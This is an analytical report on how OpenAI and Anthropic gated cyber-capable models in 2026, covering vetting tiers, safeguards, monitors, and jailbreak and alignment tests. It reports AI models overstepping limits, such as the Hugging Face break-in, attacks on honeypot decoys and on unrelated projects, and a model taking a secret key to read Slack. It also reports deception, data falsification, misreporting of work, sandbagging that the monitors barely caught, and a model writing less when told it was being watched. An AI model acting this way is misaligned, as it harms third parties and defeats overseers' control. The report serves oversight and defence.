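Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the GPT-6 models. To get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, their organisation must also have Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red users get fewer refusals. An individual with only Blue can use the newer models if their plan includes them, but with the standard refusals. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue.

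Even Red customers may not steal data, deploy malware or test a system without permission. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers unless they join the separate partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, they also can't fine-tune GPT-5.6-Cyber, so they can't train it to drop its remaining refusals.

OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it couldn't see how people used them, such as with zero data retention or on other companies' platforms. It now uses Amazon Bedrock to offer Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol and to provide GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. In 2025, Amazon didn't share customers' requests with model makers by default. If it still doesn't, OpenAI may know less about what these users do than it knows about users of its own API.

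### One request from three users

Suppose an open-source library for reading image files crashes when it opens a damaged photo. Three people each ask OpenAI's model to find the bug, work out whether an attacker could use it, and write a program that exploits it to take control of another computer.

The first is a developer who has never applied to Daybreak and uses GPT-5.6 Sol. The model can probably find the bug and suggest a repair, since OpenAI allows code review and patching under its standard safeguards. It is less likely to provide the exploit. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news report on the GPT-5.6 models, describes a classifier that OpenAI has added to its usual checks to monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. The classifier can pause an answer until a reasoning model clears or blocks it. If the developer keeps trying to get the exploit, OpenAI may review their other conversations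 and suspend the account.

The second person has Blue access as an individual. She has proved her identity, logs in with a physical security key and has switched on Daybreak. She should get more help judging whether the crash is dangerous and whether a patch has fixed it. But Blue relaxes only the systems around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model itself will probably still refuse to write the full exploit.

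The third user works for a security company with Red approval. Her administrator has enabled Daybreak Red for an internal project, and she chooses GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model will probably write the exploit, which she can run on an isolated test machine. She still isn't allowed to use it on a stranger's server, though the model may have no way to check who owns the server.

These predictions rest largely on a test OpenAI published in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced security requests, such as getting around a login or linking several flaws into one attack.

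| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because the model itself refused nearly all the requests. OpenAI intends Blue for less dangerous work than these requests involved, but it gave no similar figure for that work, so we can't tell how many needless refusals Blue prevents.

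OpenAI also published its models' responses to a single request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies often keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a program to enter their accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under both standard and Blue access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method. Nothing in the request indicated whose computer the program was for or whether the owner had agreed. In February, OpenAI had named credential theft as something its models should clearly refuse. For Red customers, it now relies much more on having approved the account.

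### More willing models and more capable ones

A permissive variant isn't necessarily better at security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI thought the variant's reports were sometimes too short. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access also did better than the variant on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps.

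OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber under its Preparedness Framework before release and rated it High, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework doesn't clearly require such testing for a variant that mainly refuses fewer requests. OpenAI released the model before publishing a system card, which it promised would include more results.

GPT-6 Cyber refuses less often than Astra, and OpenAI reported that it also did better on most security tasks, even when Astra didn't refuse. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. On another exploit test, it completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

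OpenAI added safeguards, including monitoring for actions that the user hasn't authorised, protection against stolen credentials and checks that block the most dangerous help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Customers with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing before they can use the model. OpenAI recommends but does not require some other precautions, including sandboxes and human oversight of risky work.

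### The case for vetting

Defenders had been complaining about refusals for some time, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading labs' models. OpenAI acknowledged that even vetted researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber still ran into persistent refusals, which is consistent with the 57.3% figure from its own test.

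OpenAI expects other companies to offer similarly capable models, including open-weight ones. If attackers can use those models, refusing to help a defender would only make the defender start later than the attackers.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this quotation for its announcement, so we can't infer from it what a typical customer gets. A test of refusals can't measure the kind of benefit he describes.

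There is better evidence that the models can find real flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated them all high severity and has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of these were previously unknown. It also reports that independent verification of OpenAI's results remains limited.

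OpenAI's own staff did this work, so it isn't evidence that giving vetted outsiders access is safe. The results could support arguments for or against such access, because a model that can write hundreds of working exploits would be as valuable to a criminal who got through the vetting as it is to the people who repair Linux.

### What vetting can miss

Someone who passes an identity check could still misuse the model. An employee of an approved company could turn against their employer or sell an exploit. The check makes this riskier because investigators would know whose account to examine. It would probably deter a casual criminal more than a spy service with a convincing front company. The hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and a front company could make the same claim to OpenAI's reviewers.

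OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards.

Permission is even harder to check than identity. A security company may have 50 clients, each of which has agreed to tests on only some of its machines. OpenAI can ask the company to promise to respect those limits, but would need to see the contracts to know what the limits are. OpenAI monitors whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within a user's authorisation, which helps if the user has described that authorisation honestly.

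Thieves could also take over a vetted account. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts, which should stop someone who has only a stolen password. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber to a list of approved internet addresses, so a leaked API key won't work from a thief's own computer. An attacker who has broken into a computer inside the customer's network might still get past both protections, which makes approved security companies attractive targets.

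Even when the user is honest, the model may attack a machine outside the agreed scope during a permitted test. In OpenAI's test of this behaviour, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of runs when it had no added safety instructions. GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%, but OpenAI had been offering the earlier model to Red customers since August.

### Defenders who may be left out

Many maintainers of widely used software have no employer to apply on their behalf. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) supports restricting the model for now but argues that the restriction mostly protects companies that can afford the compliance work. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may later face attacks that use similar models, without the same head start. This is one developer's blog post, but OpenAI's rules support part of the argument, since individuals can't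 apply for Red.

Some security researchers have made a related complaint about Blue. They feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This complaint becomes stronger as those models get closer to OpenAI's in capability.

Cost is another barrier. According to the same article, OpenAI's Linux project cost $1.2 million, or almost $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in Daybreak credits, aimed at government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also says it is searching open-source software for flaws at its own expense. The credits make access cheaper for defenders who qualify, but they don't help anyone whose application fails. The free searches help volunteers, but OpenAI chooses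 which projects to examine.

Defenders outside the United States may face further difficulties. OpenAI has briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but doesn't say in its Daybreak overview whether an applicant's country affects the decision. So we can't tell whether a bank in Kenya is as likely to be approved as one in Canada.

### What OpenAI has published about the results

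OpenAI writes the criteria, judges the applications and decides when to withdraw access. The security company Dragos tested some of the permissive models' protections in a mock power plant, and OpenAI improved its safeguards afterwards. But the test couldn't show whether OpenAI approves the right people.

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It appears not to have published how many people and organisations have applied, how many it has approved or rejected, or how many accounts it has suspended or removed. It also does not seem to have published how often its safeguards wrongly block approved users. The completion rates from August are the closest available measure of this, but they cover responses to requests that OpenAI selected, not the work its customers were trying to do.

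Rejection figures broken down by country and size of organisation would show whether small and foreign defenders are rejected more often than large American companies. Revocation figures would be harder to interpret. If OpenAI had removed only five accounts, it could have vetted people well or missed most of the misuse.

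## GPT-6 Astra and release at the highest cyber threshold

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a general model, on 3 September 2026, two months before it gave selected Daybreak customers GPT-6 Cyber, which was based on Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company planned to offer it to ChatGPT subscribers and API developers, most of whom it would not vet.

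### From the August warning to general access

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these rules included encrypting the model's weights, monitoring everything Astra did with tools, and testing its alignment before employees could use it widely for coding.

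After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its closed environments. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. OpenAI delayed larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra beyond those two weeks, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that it judged the safeguards good enough for release. Outsiders learned this two days before the launch, and OpenAI published the detailed test results only on launch day.

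A limited number of organisations got access on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Daybreak organisations came first and that ChatGPT subscribers and API developers would follow in the coming days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said delaying wider access would let businesses address vulnerabilities, while Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, a Greek article citing the Financial Times, said OpenAI needed more computing capacity. Both may be true, but few organisations can find and repair their flaws in a few days, so computing capacity probably explains more of the delay.

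OpenAI promised API access on its launch page without giving a date. An online model directory's entry, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra as an active API model on 8 September. By 11 September, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) distinguished generally available features from those still restricted. General API access therefore probably began between 3 and 8 September, though the directory may have relied on OpenAI's documentation instead of trying the model.

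Developers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI stores data for the usual 30 days unless it approves an eligible customer for zero data retention, which only some parts of the API support. At launch, cybersecurity safeguards limited the model to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

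Some developers reach Astra through another company. Netlify offers the model to its customers without requiring an API key (*GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners*).

### Whether Astra met the Critical definition

To count as Critical, Astra had to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

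Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI doubted this result because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate was 31.5%. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the original test gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. During the new test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits.

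The best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. Staff gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but did not suggest where to look. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. Experts noticed that the tested copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

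Outside testers had less success against the best-defended targets. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the company described two. It withheld the products' names because some users may not have fixed the flaws yet, so outsiders can't check how well defended the products were. The evidence shows a large increase in ability, but whether Astra met the definition is debatable. Given that doubt, classifying Astra as Critical was safer because it required stronger safeguards.

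### The two pathways the safeguards had to cover

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could get it to attack critical systems, such as a power grid or an international financial system. Astra could also break into a system on its own initiative while working for an honest user, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Refusal training does little to prevent the second danger, because nobody has asked for anything harmful.

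| Safeguard | Pathway | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Malicious users | Trains Astra against disguised requests written by automated attackers |
| Stricter refusals for suspect accounts | Malicious users | Astra also refuses most security work that could serve either attack or defence |
| Misuse classifiers | Malicious users | Check conversations and Astra's internal activity, and can block an answer |
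| Account enforcement and Daybreak | Malicious users | Restrict or ban suspect accounts and reserve advanced work for vetted ones |
| Alignment training | Unauthorised acts | Penalises cheating and exceeding permission |
| Confirmation policy | Unauthorised acts | Tells Astra when to ask the user, for example before a purchase |
| Misalignment monitor | Unauthorised acts | Reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task |
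| Prompt injection training | Both | Makes it harder for an outsider's hidden text to turn Astra against its user |
| Isolation and encryption at OpenAI | Both | Limit what a runaway agent can reach and make the weights harder to steal |

The misalignment monitor was the main addition for the public release. OpenAI had built it for internal use and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), extended it to all outside use of Astra with tools, at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI mostly kept the misuse classifier system it had used for GPT-5.6.

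### What the 91.5% and zero figures measure

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write requests that would get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so familiarity with the attacks can't fully explain the result.

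OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that check its answers in normal use. A harmful answer also still has to work against a real target, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of hackers who would succeed. However, attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

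OpenAI tested the whole system separately. Four private companies, given more information about the safeguards than ordinary users get, looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing.

The other figure comes from a honeypot test, in which researchers plant a decoy to see whether the model attacks it. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously tried to attack the decoy in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

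These runs also took place without the normal cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI chose tasks difficult enough to encourage cheating, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacks other people's systems in ordinary work. The test had only two kinds of decoy, so the zero doesn't show that Astra would never attack such systems. On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

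A broader test did find failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and let Astra take the next turn, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, the task was to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. This test is closer to real work than the honeypot, but its tasks came from OpenAI's employees and not the public.

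### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off. Other models simulated the internet and every target, so nobody was harmed.

In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to the exercise, writing malicious code and inventing identities to persuade the projects' developers to accept it. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Developers using Astra can therefore greatly reduce the risk by stating the limits of a task, though many will not think to do so.

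On 28 September, the institute reported that Astra had completed unrequested attacks of this kind more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as the better aligned model. The difference may partly be because Astra is better at hacking and so finishes more of the attacks it starts. Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

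Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### How far the monitor can be trusted

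The misalignment monitor reads Astra's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers or acts. These notes are a weaker guide for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra writes less and can do more without writing anything. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI gave both models instructions such as avoiding certain words in their notes, Astra complied in 60.9% of notes of about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

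In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its notes, Astra wrote much less in them, and a monitor that had access only to the notes missed some attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught them all. The production monitor has access to both, so it should have a good chance of detecting an undisguised break-in.

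The production monitor would be much less effective if Astra secretly underperformed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on coding tasks without getting caught, the monitor's first layer detected only 2.1% of the cases. There is no sign that Astra does this without instructions, but if it did so in a safety test, OpenAI could underestimate its abilities.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its alignment tests had improved. That argument is reasonable only if the tests are reliable, and Apollo's finding casts doubt on their reliability. OpenAI said it would not accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not specify the limit.

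### One paused task in Codex and in the API

Suppose a software company asks Astra to delete old test files from its cloud storage, and the agent starts deleting customer backups. The monitor runs alongside the agent but does not approve each action in advance, so some backups may be gone before it reacts. What happens next depends on the access route.

| Where Astra is working | What the monitor can do |
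|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Pause or end the task; the user can sometimes review it and continue |
| Responses API, with a lasting connection or saved reasoning | Stop the task, which cannot resume |
| Responses API, with separate requests | Send an alert, but not link the requests or pause the task |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI does not apply this monitor there |

In Codex, an employee may see an explanation and a list of what the agent did. If the backups were obsolete, she can let the task continue with the monitor still on. In the API, the task ends, and the company's software has to handle the half-finished work. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an API request often comes from a program that nobody is watching.

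The monitor is weakest when a developer sends each step as a separate request. Deleting one folder may look harmless, and the monitor can't connect it with the 20 deletions before it. The company's security team can set up automatic alerts, but someone has to read them and stop the agent.

OpenAI does not apply this monitor to Chat Completions, an older way of using the API, because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. That limitation removes the most obvious danger, but a developer could still write a program that runs whatever commands appear in Astra's replies, and the monitor would not detect it.

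Developers may also struggle to build a replacement. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and in the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated hacking tasks. Customers with zero data retention may not get a detailed explanation when OpenAI stops one of their tasks.

### The cost to legitimate work

OpenAI said before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted. The safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

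This burden falls mostly on security staff. In August, OpenAI tested Daybreak Blue only on very advanced requests, and Blue made almost no difference. The Astra system card adds results for more ordinary defensive work, where Blue makes a large difference.

| Task | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
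| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

A defender without Blue could therefore ask Astra to review code but would rarely get proof that a flaw was dangerous. At launch, even vetted defenders had to wait because OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Using Astra with looser safeguards now also requires Red approval.

The disruption to everyone else is harder to estimate. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, the monitor flagged about 0.06% of Astra's turns as serious. At that rate, a company running 10,000 similar turns a day would get about six flags. The disruption would be minor if most of the flags were for real mistakes, but OpenAI did not report how many were false alarms. It also appears not to have published how often it stops customers' tasks.

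### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the New York Times.

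According to Reporter.gr's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Fixing this is difficult, according to the same report. Jain said OpenAI wants a model to stay within its limits without becoming lazy and giving up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor and could finish more demanding work alone. Training that makes a model persistent can also make it push past a restriction, so the same training may have caused both the improvement and the failure.

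The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons. The release was only days or weeks away, and OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. But it does not seem to have published the model's test scores or the minimum scores it required. In both Astra decisions, OpenAI stressed the comparison with the previous model. If that comparison determines whether a model is released, a lab could keep meeting the standard while serious problems remained, because the standard depends on how well the last model behaved.

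OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, from its cheaper line of models. The two decisions may have differed because a less capable model can do less damage if it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Sol's predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, High for cybersecurity instead of Critical. In a test of breaking through software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems, GPT-6 Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and GPT-6 Astra against ten. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have been more capable than GPT-6 Sol or better behaved than GPT-6.1 Astra.

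On 29 September, OpenAI also launched dots, agents powered by the original GPT-6 Astra that run continuously and handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. It treated this new use as a change that needed more testing, and added an appendix to Astra's system card. One new test checked whether repeated malicious emails could get a dot to reveal private information or divert a payment.

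By 30 November, about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

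## Anthropic's Mythos models and release under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic faced a similar decision five months before OpenAI released Astra. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. In June, it released a successor to the public with classifiers that blocked most users from its strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities. A small vetted group got the same model with some of those classifiers removed. Anthropic developed this method from safeguards against biological weapons that it had introduced a year earlier.

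### The ASL-3 safeguards

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of protections that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned to models according to how dangerous they might be. Until May 2025, every Claude model had ASL-2 protections. Anthropic trained these models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated non-state attackers.

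Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but said its policy required the stricter level until it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity.

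The main change for developers was the classifiers. Anthropic runs one set in real time to block dangerous uses and a more powerful set afterwards to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks. It exempts some users from the blocking, presumably because their legitimate work would otherwise trigger it.

These classifiers covered only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, so most developers were unlikely to trigger them. Anthropic has kept them on its later frontier models. Wrongly blocked requests became a much bigger problem in 2026, when the company extended the method to hacking and most of biology.

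### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

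Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic named 11 other launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it hoped to offer abilities at this level to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

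On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, who first had to meet its security requirements. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or about 200 per partner, though users remain exposed to each flaw until it is repaired.

### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones.

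| Release in 2026 | Restricted version | General version | Storage of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations and later about 200 | None | 30-day rule announced in June |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners | Fable 5, in Claude's apps, the API and three companies' clouds | 30 days |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1, for a small set of vetted organisations | Fable 5.1, for general use | 30 days |
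| 9 November | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass a verification programme | Fable 5.2, for general use | 30 days, with an exception for some customers |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, whereas Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with different safeguards. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 therefore also indicate what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past its classifiers.

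Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's cybersecurity check has two stages. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

In Claude's apps, the request then goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. In the API, the request fails by default, and the developer's software receives a refusal with a category attached. The developer can resend the request to another model or switch on automatic fallback. A developer who only changes the model's name in an existing app could leave customers with no answer, where users of Claude's apps would get one from Opus 4.8.

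Anthropic added the classifier for AI development because it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. It is meant to detect work such as building the systems that train frontier models. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the company also has a commercial interest in this safeguard.

Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule, which also covers traffic that arrives through cloud companies, with this release. It wanted the data to investigate jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, like the 2025 espionage campaign. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

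### Why Anthropic released a model it considered dangerous

In its *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Anthropic said it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

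The strongest evidence that it might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than every specialist team. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model made up for at least some missing expertise.

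However, other expert testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to accept flawed plans. It sometimes carried out a plan even after it had identified the flaw. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

The argument for releasing Fable 5 depended on its fallback to Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. When someone asks Fable 5 to help design a virus, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so that person gets little new help unless they get past the classifiers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about hacking, where Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, and said this estimate was very uncertain.

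Classifiers do not prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing it. Withholding Fable 5 from the public would not have removed this risk, because Anthropic would still have had the weights for Mythos 5.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers, which covers models that still need people to complete large operations. But the model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's defences, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic added the cybersecurity classifiers because of results like these, although the tier didn't require them. Its labels are hard to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic kept a model in its lower tier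 from the public while OpenAI sold one that it had placed at its highest level.

### How well the classifiers held

Anthropic was more concerned about universal jailbreaks than about task-specific ones, which work for only one task.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours; two task-specific jailbreaks |
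| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; several steps of some attacks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit, using a method that took five days to adapt |
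| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No ransomware after about 20 hours |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | No harmful answers to single requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks |

Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by launch, but the 1,000 hours of attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because people spent them attacking Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with an API account could do both. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and retry over as many as 400 turns, so its 5% success rate is a better guide to what such a criminal could do, though some of the tasks it completed were simple and had legitimate uses.

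The UK institute's result is more worrying because it came so quickly and its testers were still working when Anthropic released the model. They hadn't reliably completed a long attack, but they were modifying their method to try. The institute warned that the hours its testers took are a poor measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models, because they worked under time pressure and in a new test setting. The unnamed partner's perfect score should be read alongside the institute's success with single questions, since the partner used jailbreaks that were already public.

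In a test of exploit writing where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker could get some preparatory work done before being flagged.

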